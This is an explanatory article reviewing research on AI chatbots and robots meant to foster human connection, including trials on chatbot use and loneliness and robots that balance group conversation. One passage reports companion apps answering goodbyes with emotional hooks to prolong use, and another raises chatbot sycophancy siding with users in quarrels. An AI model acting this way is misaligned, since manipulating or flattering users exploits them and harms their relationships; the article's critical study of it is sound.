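# AI systems designed to strengthen relationships between people

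## What does it mean for an AI system to strengthen human relationships?

Most conversational AI deals with one person at a time. A smaller group of robots and chatbots is designed to help people get on better with each other or see more of each other. Researchers work on such systems in robotics, elder care, autism therapy and the study of online conversation, and policy bodies have started to take an interest. Partnership on AI's *AI & Human Connection* programme, which brings together technology companies, universities and civil society groups, starts from the question of how to build AI that strengthens human connection. However, the guidance it is drafting covers the narrower question of how chatbots should respond to people in a mental-health crisis.

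Suppose Ruth, a lonely 76-year-old whose husband died in the spring, types to an app most evenings. In one design, the app asks about her day, brings up the opera she mentioned last week and, when she writes that she is going to bed, offers her one more story. Her conversations get longer. In another design, when Ruth mentions Joan, a neighbour she used to play cards with, the app offers to write Joan a message proposing a visit on Thursday afternoon. If Ruth agrees, the app sends the message, puts the visit in her calendar and ends the conversation. Either app might cheer her up that evening, but only the second is likely to lead to a visit from Joan.

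Facilitation is an AI system's effect of increasing or improving contact between people, as with Joan's visit. Displacement means that time with an AI system, or help from it, takes the place of contact with people. Ruth displaces contact if she doesn't answer Joan's calls because the app is easier company, and also if she asks the app about the boiler when she used to ask her nephew. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this second, less obvious kind among people who used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. One app can both bring Joan in and reduce contact with the nephew, so we need to know the balance between the two effects.

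Engagement is how much people use a product, counted in minutes, messages or return visits. A company can measure it from its own server data, which don't show whether people visit each other in person. Engagement is also a poor measure of whether users enjoy the product. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play the user on popular companion apps and say goodbye 1,200 times. In 37% of cases the app answered with an emotional hook, such as "You're leaving already?" or the offer of a selfie. In experiments with 3,300 US adults, such replies increased use after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, drove the increase.

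### Loneliness and social isolation

WHO's *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025) describes loneliness as a painful feeling that comes from a gap between the connections a person wants and the ones they have. Social isolation means having too few connections, whether or not the person minds. WHO estimates that loneliness affects one in six people worldwide. It has less data on isolation, but estimates that it affects up to one in three older adults and one in four adolescents.

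Loneliness or isolation can fall while the other stays the same. Suppose Ruth moves to a retirement complex and now eats with eight people a day instead of alone. She is much less isolated, but she finds them dull and misses her husband, and she is as lonely as before. If she instead stays at home, sees nobody, and feels less alone because of the app, her loneliness has fallen but her isolation hasn't.

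Real users show a similar split. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot. On a standard questionnaire, 90% of them scored as lonely, and 90% also reported medium to high social support. Feeling supported isn't the same as seeing people often, so this illustrates the point only loosely, but it shows that people can be lonely even when they have others to turn to.

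Evaluators of an AI system can't use a loneliness questionnaire in place of a count of the user's human contacts. An app that lowers loneliness by keeping its user company may do that person some good, but it has not facilitated human relationships in the sense used here.

### Four ways of acting

An AI system can act on relationships between people in at least four ways.

- It can join a conversation among several people: a small robot on a meeting table turns to the colleague who has not spoken and asks for her view.
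- It can help two people communicate: a chatbot offers a father a calmer wording of the text he is about to send his ex-wife about the school holidays.
- It can give practice in skills for use with people: an autistic boy rehearses taking turns in a game with a robot so that he can join in at break time.
- It can prompt contact: a device beside an armchair suggests ringing a daughter and offers to place the call.

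*Social Mediation through Robots* (Weisswange, Javed and colleagues, 2024) defines social mediation robots as robots that change behaviour within a group by deliberately influencing how its members interact. Many social robots already work in elder care, autism therapy and teaching, but typically with one person at a time, and any effect on that person's other relationships may be a by-product. Weisswange and colleagues reviewed 1,633 publications and found 89 distinct designs for robots that deliberately influence a group.

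The four ways differ in how much still has to go right after the system acts. In the meeting, everyone is already in the room, so if the quiet colleague answers, the conversation has already improved. The father still has to send the message, and his ex-wife has to take it well. The boy's practice helps only if he uses the skill later at school, which researchers call carry-over. The suggestion to ring a daughter does nothing unless the person rings and she picks up. Practice with the robot may also take time away from other children, in which case the skill has to help the boy at least as much as that time would have.

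One product can combine several of these and also offer company. ElliQ, a talking robot shaped like a desk lamp for older people who live alone, chats with its owner and offers to set up phone and video calls. Its maker, Intuition Robotics, has a written principle that AI should strengthen relationships between people and not replace them. Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues (2026), two of whom work for the company, reproduce and analyse this principle in *Building a companion*. The company also advertises on its website more than 55 interactions per user per day, against 6.3 for ChatGPT. That much use can be consistent with the principle, but the figure measures engagement, and a buyer can't tell from it how many of those interactions led to a phone call.

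Replika also mixes aims, offering both company and practice for human relationships. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, in an article in The Hill, compared the app to a gym for relationships, where people rehearse opening up, and called it a "bridge" to talking with others. In CMSWire's *Can AI Be Your Best Friend*, she also describes a future Replika that might nudge its user to call a friend.

*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) takes the bridge idea seriously as a design goal. It proposes companions with a fixed lifespan that users know about from the start, role-play that the app clearly marks as fiction, and an ending that leaves the user with skills for dealing with people. The fixed lifespan seems to me the important part, because a companion is a bridge only if its user goes on to connect with people. A shy user may enjoy rehearsing every night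 and never open up to anyone, and for that user the app is a substitute for human relationships, whatever its founder intended.

It is hard to say how often chatbots replace time with other people. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented personas, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. At the follow-up, those who were more socially involved with the chatbots spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with others reported lower well-being. Chatbots could have replaced time with people, or people with little company could have turned to chatbots. The study can't fully separate these explanations because it measured chatbot use and in-person time in the same follow-up survey.

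### Displacement or stimulation

Researchers already disagreed in the 1990s, when home internet use spread, about how the technology would affect friendships. *Online Communication and Adolescent Well-Being* (Valkenburg and Peter, 2007) compares two hypotheses. The displacement hypothesis holds that time online replaces time with existing friends, which weakens those friendships and lowers well-being. The stimulation hypothesis holds that people use the technology to keep up with their friends, see more of them, and end up better off.

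In both hypotheses, online communication changes how much time teenagers spend with friends, which affects the quality of their friendships and, in turn, their well-being. The hypotheses differ on whether online communication increases or reduces that time.

Valkenburg and Peter tested the stimulation hypothesis on 1,210 Dutch internet users aged 10 to 17. As the hypothesis predicts, instant messaging was associated with more time with friends and, through that, with better friendships and higher well-being. Public chatrooms showed no such effect, probably because only 37% of participants often or always used them to talk to existing friends, compared with 91% for instant messaging.

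Kraut and colleagues reported in 1998 that new internet users had become less socially involved. *Internet Paradox Revisited*, a three-year follow-up of 208 of those users, found that the harm had faded. A second sample did well overall, but extraverts and people with plenty of social support gained most, a pattern the paper calls "rich get richer". That should worry anyone designing for lonely people, who do not start out socially rich. *Online–Offline Social Interaction, Interpersonal Well-Being, and Age Cohort Resilience Among Chinese Adolescents* (Sun, 2026) found that among 1,486 Chinese adolescents, those who communicated more online also went out more with friends. The data come from a single survey wave, though, and the link may reflect outgoing teenagers doing more of both.

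When Maples and colleagues asked student users of the AI companion Replika how it had affected their human relationships, 23% described stimulation, 8% described displacement and 69% reported neither. These figures exclude 30 students who said the app had stopped them attempting suicide, among whom stimulation was more common. Stimulation was reported about three times as often as displacement, but the results are self-reported, all the students had used the app for over a month, and the study had no comparison group of similar students who didn't use it.

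Messaging also differs from a chatbot because a friend reads the messages, which is why it stimulated friendships. No person reads what Ruth writes to the chatbot, so it can stimulate contact only indirectly, through something like the practice or prompting described above. Displacement is more direct, since the app only has to take up time she would have spent with people. If it replaces television instead, Ruth sees Joan as much as she did before.

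### Randomised trials and the size of an effect

Surveys leave open what causes what, which is why randomised trials are so important. In these trials, researchers assign people by chance to use the chatbot or do something else. Large groups formed this way start out alike on average in age, health and sociability, and in things nobody thought to measure. If they differ at the end by more than luck would produce, the researchers can attribute the difference to what people were assigned to do.

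A study of whether a chatbot reduces loneliness needs a comparison group, because people tend to join such studies at a low point and some would feel better in a month whatever they did. Others improve because a researcher takes an interest in them. A study that follows only the chatbot's users can't separate these improvements from the chatbot's effect.

A trial's comparison group also determines which question it answers. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a trial in which 296 first-term students spent two weeks texting an unfamiliar fellow student, chatting with a supportive chatbot, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Chatbot users felt less negative than the journal writers after their sessions, but their loneliness fell no further; only the students who texted a person ended up less lonely. Comparing the chatbot with the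 journal measures its benefit over doing almost nothing, while comparing it with a fellow student tests whether it could take a person's place. An app could easily do better than the journal but worse than the student.

Loneliness has no natural unit, so researchers usually report effects in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. A common calculation is:

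effect = (change in the treated group − change in the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation at the start

Suppose loneliness scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 10. Over a trial, the treated group's average drops 3 points and the comparison group's drops 2. The difference of −1 point, divided by the standard deviation, gives an effect of −0.1. Zhao and colleagues measured about the same effect on loneliness when ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for two weeks and a comparison group gave them up for a day.

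An effect of about −0.1 standard deviations on loneliness is small. If scores follow a bell curve, it would move a person from the middle, where half of people are lonelier, to a point where about 54% are. An effect of −0.5 would move the same person to about 69%. The psychologist Jacob Cohen's rule of thumb treats 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. Small effects can still matter when a product has hundreds of millions of users, and an average can hide that some people gained a lot while others lost.

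Trials with more participants can distinguish smaller effects from chance. Zhao and colleagues surveyed 625 people repeatedly and could just about detect an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation. A robot trial with fifteen people in each group, measured once at the end, has a good chance of detecting an effect only if it is around a full standard deviation or larger. When a trial of that size finds no difference, there may still be a useful effect.

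## Do ordinary chatbots draw people away from each other?

Companies design most chatbots to answer questions or keep one user company, with little thought for that user's friends. If these chatbots reduce their users' contact with other people, a system meant to bring people together has to make up for that loss before it adds anything. The two largest trials that compared more chatbot use with less suggest that more use reduces contact, though probably only modestly for the average person. Smaller trials mostly found no effect on loneliness, and people often feel better straight after a chat.

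### Two weeks without AI assistants

An assistant can affect people's social lives even if they never confide in it. Suppose Ruth's nephew uses ChatGPT to write his work reports in half the time. He could spend the hours he saves visiting Ruth. He may also stop asking a colleague for help wording a difficult paragraph and having lunch with her afterwards. Most use is practical like this. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection.

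Zhao and colleagues had people stop using AI assistants to see whether the time saved by using them outweighs the lost conversations. They recruited 625 US adults who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and would accept $40 a week to give up AI. They randomly assigned 306 to abstain for fourteen days and 319 to abstain for one day. The second group abstained for a day so that both groups would feel they were in the same experiment, which makes people less likely to quit or to give the answers they think researchers want. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each ChatGPT account for messages from other devices.

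The small fall in loneliness (0.10 standard deviations) came with more contact between people. In-person interactions rose by 0.18 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group, and people's sense of having support rose by 0.10 more. The fourteen-day group also reported more interactions in short daily surveys, and the gap widened over time.

The paper's abstract lists a significant increase in time spent socialising, but the average difference of 0.13 standard deviations had a p-value of 0.077. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in thirteen, which misses the usual cut-off of one in twenty. The growth of the gap over the two weeks was much clearer.

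Mood and general well-being didn't change significantly. Working hours didn't change either, which counts against the idea that assistants free up time for friends. If they did, people who lost access to them should have worked longer or socialised less.

At the end, the researchers asked the fourteen-day group to describe in their own words how their social lives had changed. About 8% of the answers mentioned turning to people for help or conversation that the writer would otherwise have got from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. These cases resemble Ruth's boiler question. In addition, 19% of answers mentioned seeking out more interaction in general, and 9% mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions, while 42% described little or no change.

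Zhao and colleagues also estimated how much of the fall in loneliness came from changes in social life. People who were socialising more, or enjoying it more, after one week tended to be less lonely at the end of the study, and enjoyment seemed to matter about twice as much as time spent socialising. This analysis was exploratory, and the study randomised only access to AI, so some third factor could have made people both more sociable and less lonely.

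Money is one possible explanation. Anyone who abstained for the full fourteen days earned an $80 bonus, while the bonus for the single day was $5.71. The larger bonus could have paid for a few dinners with friends, and the design can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of abstaining. Participants also knew what they were giving up, and someone who already believed that AI isolates people might report feeling less lonely without it. Among people who reached the final survey, 81% of the fourteen-day group had fully followed the rules, compared with 92% of the one-day group.

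Drop-out was uneven too, with 86% of the fourteen-day group and 74% of the one-day group completing the final survey. If people in the one-day group whose lives were improving were too busy to answer it, those who remained would show less improvement than the whole group, and abstaining would look better than it was. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data to correct for drop-out and got estimates of similar size, which is reassuring, but reweighting can correct only for differences that the surveys measured.

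Two weeks after the trial, with everyone free to use AI again, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, larger than before. Only 442 of the 625 people answered this follow-up (76% of the fourteen-day group and 66% of the other), so it is much weaker evidence than the main result. The fourteen-day group said they were still using AI less, but among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups didn't differ significantly in messages or minutes. The larger gap may be because people had got back into the habit of asking each other things, or because the people who stayed to the end were the ones who had liked the experiment.

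### Adding a daily conversation

Most people in that trial used ChatGPT for work and errands. Confiding in a chatbot might have a different effect, and technology leaders have promoted it as a remedy for loneliness. To test this, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked a random half of a large sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice. The other half carried on as usual. After 28 days, the people asked to have these conversations were lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed than the others, and they ate more dinners alone.

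*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the chatbot group in the 12,365-person trial spent less time in person with friends and family. Yet this group found its AI conversations pleasant, and more so than the comparison group found theirs. A developer who asked users to rate each chat would have concluded that the product was working.

Before the trial, the researchers set out competing predictions in their analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026). Talking through worries with an AI might help people make sense of them, and calmer people might then get on better with their friends. Alternatively, daily conversations might keep people focused on their problems, and the AI might replace a friend because it is convenient. The plan also raised the possibility that an AI would side with the user in a quarrel, so that the user held on to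 a grievance when they might otherwise have made up. This would be a social harm of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user.

The results fit the pessimistic predictions, but they don't show which mechanism produced them. Fréget told Osmonbekov that some conversations may prolong rumination and leave a person "slightly less inclined to go out". The researchers never saw the conversations, so they can't check them for signs of this.

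A bigger weakness is that the comparison group did nothing new, so the trial doesn't show how much of the effect of daily personal conversations with AI comes from the AI itself. People might also end up lonelier if they wrote about their feelings, goals and concerns in a notebook every day, because the exercise would remind them of what they lack.

The abstract gives the direction of each change but not its size. The planned sample was large enough to detect a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations, which would move someone in the middle of the loneliness scale past only about 2% of other people. A statistically significant result from this trial could therefore be too small for almost anyone to notice in their own life.

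On the other hand, the trial estimates the effect of asking people to talk to an AI, and some of them won't have done it. If the request affects people only through the conversations, then:

effect on those who took it up = effect of being asked ÷ extra share of people who took it up

For example, if the effect were 0.05 and the extra take-up were 50%, the effect on the people who started talking to an AI would be 0.10. Fréget and colleagues had participants count their own days of conversation, so errors in those counts would affect any such calculation.

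Other researchers gave their comparison groups something to do. In *Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026), some first-term students wrote in a journal while others used Sam, a Discord chatbot instructed to listen, validate feelings and check in. The students who used Sam ended up no lonelier than the journal writers, which is some evidence against the idea that confiding in a chatbot is harmful in itself.

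According to UBC Psychology, Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to respond with empathy to a person. Li's explanation is that a chatbot's user never has the chance to give anything back. That fits the data, but the study did not randomly assign students to give or withhold support, so it is still a guess about why texting a person worked. Students with a human partner were also the most likely to keep up the routine after the study ended. A very simple program could arrange such pairings.

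In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing text-based word games. Word games are a sensible comparison because they take the same time on the same kind of device without imitating company. After three weeks, the two groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness, the health of their social lives or their relationships.

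Guingrich and Graziano think that this average hides a pattern. People who wanted company more at the start tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who did so reported larger effects on their dealings with friends and family. But this finding doesn't show whether the effects were helpful or harmful. Participants rated the chatbot's influence from harmful to helpful, with 4 as the neutral point, and the researchers scored each answer by its distance from 4, so answers of 1 and 7 both got a 3.

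### Why heavier users look worse off

The best-known result in this area comes from a trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use different versions of a chatbot for four weeks. Some typed, some talked to a chatbot with a neutral voice, and some talked to one with a more expressive voice. Their conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbots, about eleven per person per day.

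In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, Fang and colleagues reported some differences between these conditions. In the revised version, they report no significant effect of any condition on loneliness, socialising with people, emotional dependence or problematic use. A voice or a personal topic made no detectable difference, but everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial doesn't show whether having one affects these outcomes.

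Participants in the trial who chose to use the chatbot more also fared consistently worse, whichever version they had. The trial can't show that heavy use harms people, though news reports often make that claim from this kind of finding. Participants were randomly assigned to type or talk, but they chose how long to use the chatbot.

Two people might use the same expressive-voice chatbot for a month. One goes through a break-up in the second week, starts talking to the chatbot for forty minutes a night, and is lonelier at the end of the month. The other has an uneventful month and uses it for five minutes a day. The heavier user ends up worse off, but the break-up caused both the loneliness and the long conversations. Adjusting for how lonely each person was at the start wouldn't account for the break-up, because it came later. To learn how time spent with the chatbot affects loneliness,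 researchers would have to randomly assign how long each person uses it.

Surveys of the general population have the same problem, and there is good evidence that unhappy people turn to chatbots. CRÉDOC, a French institute that studies living conditions, asked people which of five complaints, including insomnia, back pain and depression, they had suffered in the past month. Of those with four or five, 17% used AI for emotional or relational purposes, compared with 6% of those with none. Among all the people who used AI this way, 40% said they always or often felt alone, compared with 18% of everyone else. *Relationship between use of AI conversation tools and loneliness discovered* (Bükow, 2025) describes a similar link in a survey of nearly 3,300 adults in Germany. The link was strongest among men and young people.

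*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When loneliness was measured with a single question about emotional isolation, more chatbot use predicted more loneliness later. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict feeling less connected later. The answer therefore depends on the questionnaire, and *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) notes that Folk and Dunn present their analyses as exploratory.

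The year-long survey of Character.AI users by Zhang and colleagues gives a sense of how large displacement might be if the link were causal. Users who interacted one standard deviation more intensively with the chatbots spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people in person. One standard deviation more time with people went with about 0.14 more well-being. Multiplying the two gives the part of the link that runs through human contact:

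−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02 standard deviations of well-being

That number is very small and comes from the 37% of the original sample who answered the second survey. It also measures differences between users, all of whom had chosen a companion app.

Zhao and colleagues found that when people gave up a chatbot, the fall in their loneliness didn't depend on how many minutes a day they had used it. If each extra minute did harm, the heaviest users should have benefited most. People with older accounts did benefit more, and the researchers suggest that AI becomes part of a person's routines over time, so removing it changes more of the day. If so, a long-standing user might lose human contact through a few short exchanges that each replace a question to a friend, and total minutes would be a poor guide to how much contact is lost. They tested the effect of minutes only among people who already used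 ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, so the result doesn't cover light users.

### Why the trials disagree

Other experiments, including those in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), have found that talking to a chatbot can make people feel less lonely. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?*, a single 15-minute conversation with a warm and empathetic chatbot reduced participants' reported loneliness about as much as talking to a person did. A chatbot that was helpful but not empathetic had a small effect, and one instructed to be useless had none, so the relief depended on how the chatbot behaved and didn't come simply from having something to do. People who chatted for 15 minutes a day for a week also reported feeling less lonely.

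These findings are compatible with the others because the researchers asked about loneliness at different times. If Ruth rates her loneliness just after a friendly chat, her answer mostly reflects the chat, but if she looks back a fortnight later on how often she has lacked company, it reflects Joan not having visited. Similarly, in the student trial, Sam improved mood after sessions but did not reduce loneliness.

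Relief in the evening might even contribute to displacement. People call each other partly to stop feeling lonely, so if a chat eases Ruth's loneliness, she may be less likely to call Joan that night. None of these trials tested this directly, but it would explain how people can enjoy their conversations, as the French participants did, and still eat alone more often.

The number of people in each trial explains much of the remaining disagreement. A rough rule gives the smallest effect that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting when it compares two groups once at the end:

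smallest detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × √(2 ÷ number of people per group)

Fréget and colleagues planned for 4,000 people per group after drop-out. For groups of that size the rule gives 0.06, which matches the figure in their plan. The table applies the same rule to the other trials.

| Trial | What people did | Compared with | Length | Smallest detectable effect (standard deviations) | Result for loneliness |
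|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Gave up AI assistants | Giving them up for one day | 2 weeks | 0.22 | Fell more |
| Fréget and colleagues | Had a daily personal chat with AI | Carrying on as usual | 4 weeks | 0.06 | Rose |
| Li and colleagues | Texted a supportive chatbot | Writing a daily sentence | 2 weeks | 0.40 | No clear difference |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Chatted with Replika | Playing word games | 3 weeks | 0.41 | No clear difference |
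| Fang and colleagues | Used one type of chatbot | Using another type | 4 weeks | 0.22 | No clear difference |

Researchers can detect smaller effects than the rule implies by using people's starting scores or by surveying them repeatedly, as Zhao and colleagues did. Starting scores that correlate at 0.7 with final scores would lower the threshold for Guingrich and Graziano's trial from 0.41 to about 0.30. Even then, if Replika raised loneliness by 0.1 standard deviations, a trial of that size would detect it only about one time in six, and it would be just as likely to miss a benefit of the same size.

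The null results therefore don't contradict the French trial. They make it unlikely that using a chatbot for a few weeks greatly raises or lowers the average person's loneliness. The benefit to students who texted a stranger is notable because it showed up in a trial too small to detect subtle effects.

The two trials that found a downside also measured different things. Zhao and colleagues tested whether established users benefited from stopping, while Fréget and colleagues tested whether starting was harmful, including for many people who would never have chosen to confide in an AI. People who choose to download a companion app may get more out of it than people who talk to one because a survey company asked them to, but they may also come to depend on it more.

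Few of these participants had little human contact to begin with. First-term students live among thousands of other people who are looking for friends, and the ChatGPT users were willing to give it up for $40 a week. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on the student trial, told UBC Psychology that companions could be valuable for more isolated people, such as some older adults. Older adults' experience with companion robots has been studied separately. A chatbot that replaces some of a student's conversations may replace none for a housebound widower who has nobody to talk to, though it won't bring him visitors either.

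## How can a robot improve a conversation between people?

A robot on a table between several people can act on their conversation while it is going on, whereas a chatbot on a phone can at most direct its user towards other people. A social mediation robot does a small part of the job of a good host, who notices and responds when one person does most of the talking, a newcomer gives up trying to join in, or two colleagues start to quarrel. Most experiments on these robots date from 2015 to 2023, when the robots followed simple rules or a hidden operator controlled them. Language models have started to run them only in the last few years.

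### How the robot works

The robot's software has to identify who is speaking. Komura, Ozaki and Yamada (2024), in *Robot can reduce superior's dominance in group discussions with human social hierarchy*, describe a robot 28 centimetres tall that sits on a table with a set of microphones while a senior doctor and two juniors discuss a medical problem. The microphones detect which direction each voice comes from. The robot reacts only if speech keeps coming from the same place for a few tenths of a second, so a quick "mm-hm" doesn't set it off. Neto, Correia and colleagues (2023), in *The Robot Made Us Hear Each Other*, instead gave a lapel microphone to each child in groups of two sighted children and one with a visual impairment. The child with the impairment may find it hard to join a conversation that relies partly on glances.

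The software then estimates what the group lacks. Both of these systems add up each person's speaking time and pick out whoever has spoken least. Other designs listen for raised voices as a sign of conflict, or wait for a long silence. Many designs skip this step. In Weisswange and colleagues' review, which covers work up to September 2023, 36 of the 89 designs act at set times or when the task reaches a certain stage, and none responds to the group's emotions.

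Komura's robot turns towards the speaker, and once a minute it turns to the quietest person, opens both hands and asks "What do you think?" Neto's wheeled robot drives over to a child, lights up in that child's colour and calls the child by name, so that a blind child can hear it coming. Other robots tell jokes, praise a speaker, look at someone for a while or admit a mistake.

When a robot prompts a quiet person to speak, the conversation improves only if she answers and the others respond to what she says. If they just wait for her to finish, the robot has increased her speaking time without improving how anyone interacts with her.

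Weisswange and colleagues fit these steps into a model that researchers have long used for work groups. It has three parts:

- Inputs are in place before the conversation starts: who the people are, how well they know each other, the room and the task.
- Processes are what goes on between them, such as who interrupts and who asks whom for an opinion.
- Outcomes are what remains afterwards: the quality of a decision, how satisfied each person is, how close the group has become. They feed into the inputs the next time the group meets.

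The review adds a mediator to this model, with its own body, role, reputation and actions. In the model, the mediator can change outcomes only by changing the processes between people. A robot that everyone likes has therefore achieved nothing as a mediator if people go on treating each other as before. Some researchers nevertheless judged their robot by how much people liked it.

Speaking time doesn't fit easily into the model. Weisswange and colleagues call it a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for what one cares about, which here might be a good decision or a sense of belonging. About 80% of the designs include proxies among their goals, and 17 have no other goals.

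### Eleven approaches

The 89 designs come from 116 publications. Weisswange and colleagues sort their aims into eleven approaches, which overlap.

Four of the approaches help groups work together, reach decisions, come up with ideas, and learn. The robot might assign roles, summarise the discussion so far, or have children teach it something together. In one experiment with real work teams, teams performed better when the robot led by organising the work, and were more engaged with the task when it led by inspiring them.

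A robot can try to prevent or repair trouble between people by managing conflict or establishing norms. In one experiment, when two small children wanted the same toy, a robot pointed out the dispute and suggested ways to settle it. The children resolved more disputes constructively than they did with a robot that didn't intervene. *Design and evaluation of a peripheral robotic conversation companion* describes Kip1, a desk object that monitors how two people speak to each other and is meant to encourage them to be less aggressive. Norms are harder to design for because people dislike machines that judge them. One concept, which exists only as a design, would nudge passengers to give up a seat to someone who needs it.

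Two more approaches are lifting a group's mood and helping people understand and support each other. In one study, a small object made attentive movements while one person told another about a problem. People rated the emotional support they got as better with the object there, although a third said it had made no difference.

The remaining three are forming a group, building a team and including an outsider. Fribo, a device for friends who live apart, lets them hear sounds of each other's daily life. *Serious Play to Encourage Socialization between Unfamiliar Children* (2025) tested a LEGO robot with preschool children who had never met. The robot introduced itself, and the children learned each other's names. Repeating its words and copying its movements together made them laugh. The children mostly didn't take in the story that the designers had written for the robot to act out.

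A host could do nearly all of this, but most conversations have no host. People may also take some things better from a machine. A robot doesn't get embarrassed when it points out that someone is being rude, and both sides of a dispute may see it as neutral. *What Could a Social Mediator Robot Do?* (Weisswange, Javed and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which people negotiating how to split up a company were more satisfied with the result when a remotely operated robot mediated than when a person or a screen did. Robots can also take forms that no human mediator could. Some are stools that slowly turn the people sitting on them to face each other.

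Most of this work is at an early stage. Of the 89 designs, 16 exist only on paper and 14 are first prototypes. Researchers tested 49 with people in a laboratory and ten in something like the intended setting. In 23 of those 59 tests, a person controlled the robot, so those 23 show how people respond to a well-timed intervention but not whether a machine can time one. Only 24 teams reported a statistically significant effect, and what they compared their robots with varied widely.

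### Participation balance

Participation balance is how evenly a group shares speaking time or turns. Designers like it because software can calculate it during the conversation, and because psychologists have found that groups that share turns more evenly tend to solve problems better.

An invented example shows how it works. Ruth, Joan and a neighbour, Malcolm, meet to plan a weekly card evening. A robot sits on the table, switched off for the first ten minutes. In that time they speak for 500 seconds between them: Malcolm for 300, Joan for 150 and Ruth for 50. A simple measure, which both Neto's and Komura's teams use in some form, adds up how far each person is from an equal share:

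unevenness = |Malcolm's share − ⅓| + |Joan's share − ⅓| + |Ruth's share − ⅓|

It is 0 if all three speak equally and 1.33 if one person does all the talking. Here it is 0.27 + 0.03 + 0.23 = 0.53.

Someone now switches the robot on. Once a minute, it checks whether anyone has had less than 20% of the speaking time so far. If so, it turns to that person at the next pause and asks what they think. Ruth starts to answer, Joan picks up one of her suggestions, and Malcolm talks less.

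| | First ten minutes | Next ten minutes | All twenty minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malcolm | 300 s (60%) | 225 s (45%) | 525 s (52.5%) |
| Joan | 150 s (30%) | 150 s (30%) | 300 s (30%) |
| Ruth | 50 s (10%) | 125 s (25%) | 175 s (17.5%) |
| Unevenness | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The conversation is much more even, but the robot still asks Ruth what she thinks every minute because her share of the whole meeting is below 20%, although she now speaks a quarter of the time. If the rule counted only the last five minutes, the robot would stop after about four prompts. Neto's team had a similar problem with their own rule. In pilot tests, people felt uncomfortable when the robot kept singling out the same person.

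The formula used to measure balance also matters. Asano, Litman and colleagues compare several in *What metrics of participation balance predict outcomes of collaborative learning*. Suppose two people in one group talk equally and the third is almost silent, while in another group one person talks for 77% of the time and the others share the rest. A formula based on entropy, a measure of how spread out the talk is, rates the two groups as about equally uneven. A concentration index, which runs from 0 to 1, gives 0.66 for the group with the dominant talker and only 0.50 for the group with the silent member. A robot that aims to lower the index will therefore work harder at restraining a talker than at drawing out a silent person.

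Asano and colleagues also looked at which kind of balance goes with learning, in two studies where pairs of students taught maths to a robot (13 pairs in each). Pairs learned more when the two students had said a similar number of words to each other. How evenly they split the conversation with the robot made no clear difference. The samples are tiny and the link may not be causal, since a student who understands the problem has more to say about it. Still, balancing how much people say to each other may matter more than balancing how often they answer the robot's prompts.

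### What the experiments found

In *Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team*, Traeger, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues (2020) had 51 groups of three people play 30 rounds of a railway-building game on tablets with a humanoid robot as the fourth player. If one player failed, the whole team failed. After each round, the robot either made a vulnerable remark, such as admitting a mistake or telling a joke, made a neutral remark about the game, or said nothing.

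People who played with the vulnerable robot talked for an average of 254 seconds during the game, compared with 124 with the neutral robot and 120 with the silent one. About 88% of the talk they addressed to someone in particular went to their human teammates, almost the same proportion as with the neutral robot, so they weren't just talking more to the robot. They were also more likely to describe their group as fun. Traeger and colleagues think the robot's remarks made people more comfortable, which is plausible in a game where one player's mistake makes the whole team fail.

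A balance score can miss differences in how much people talk and how much they enjoy it. In the same experiment, Traeger and colleagues scored how far each person was from an equal share of the talk, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.14 with the vulnerable robot, 0.14 with the neutral robot and 0.25 with the silent one. But people with the vulnerable robot talked twice as much as people with the neutral one and enjoyed the conversation more.

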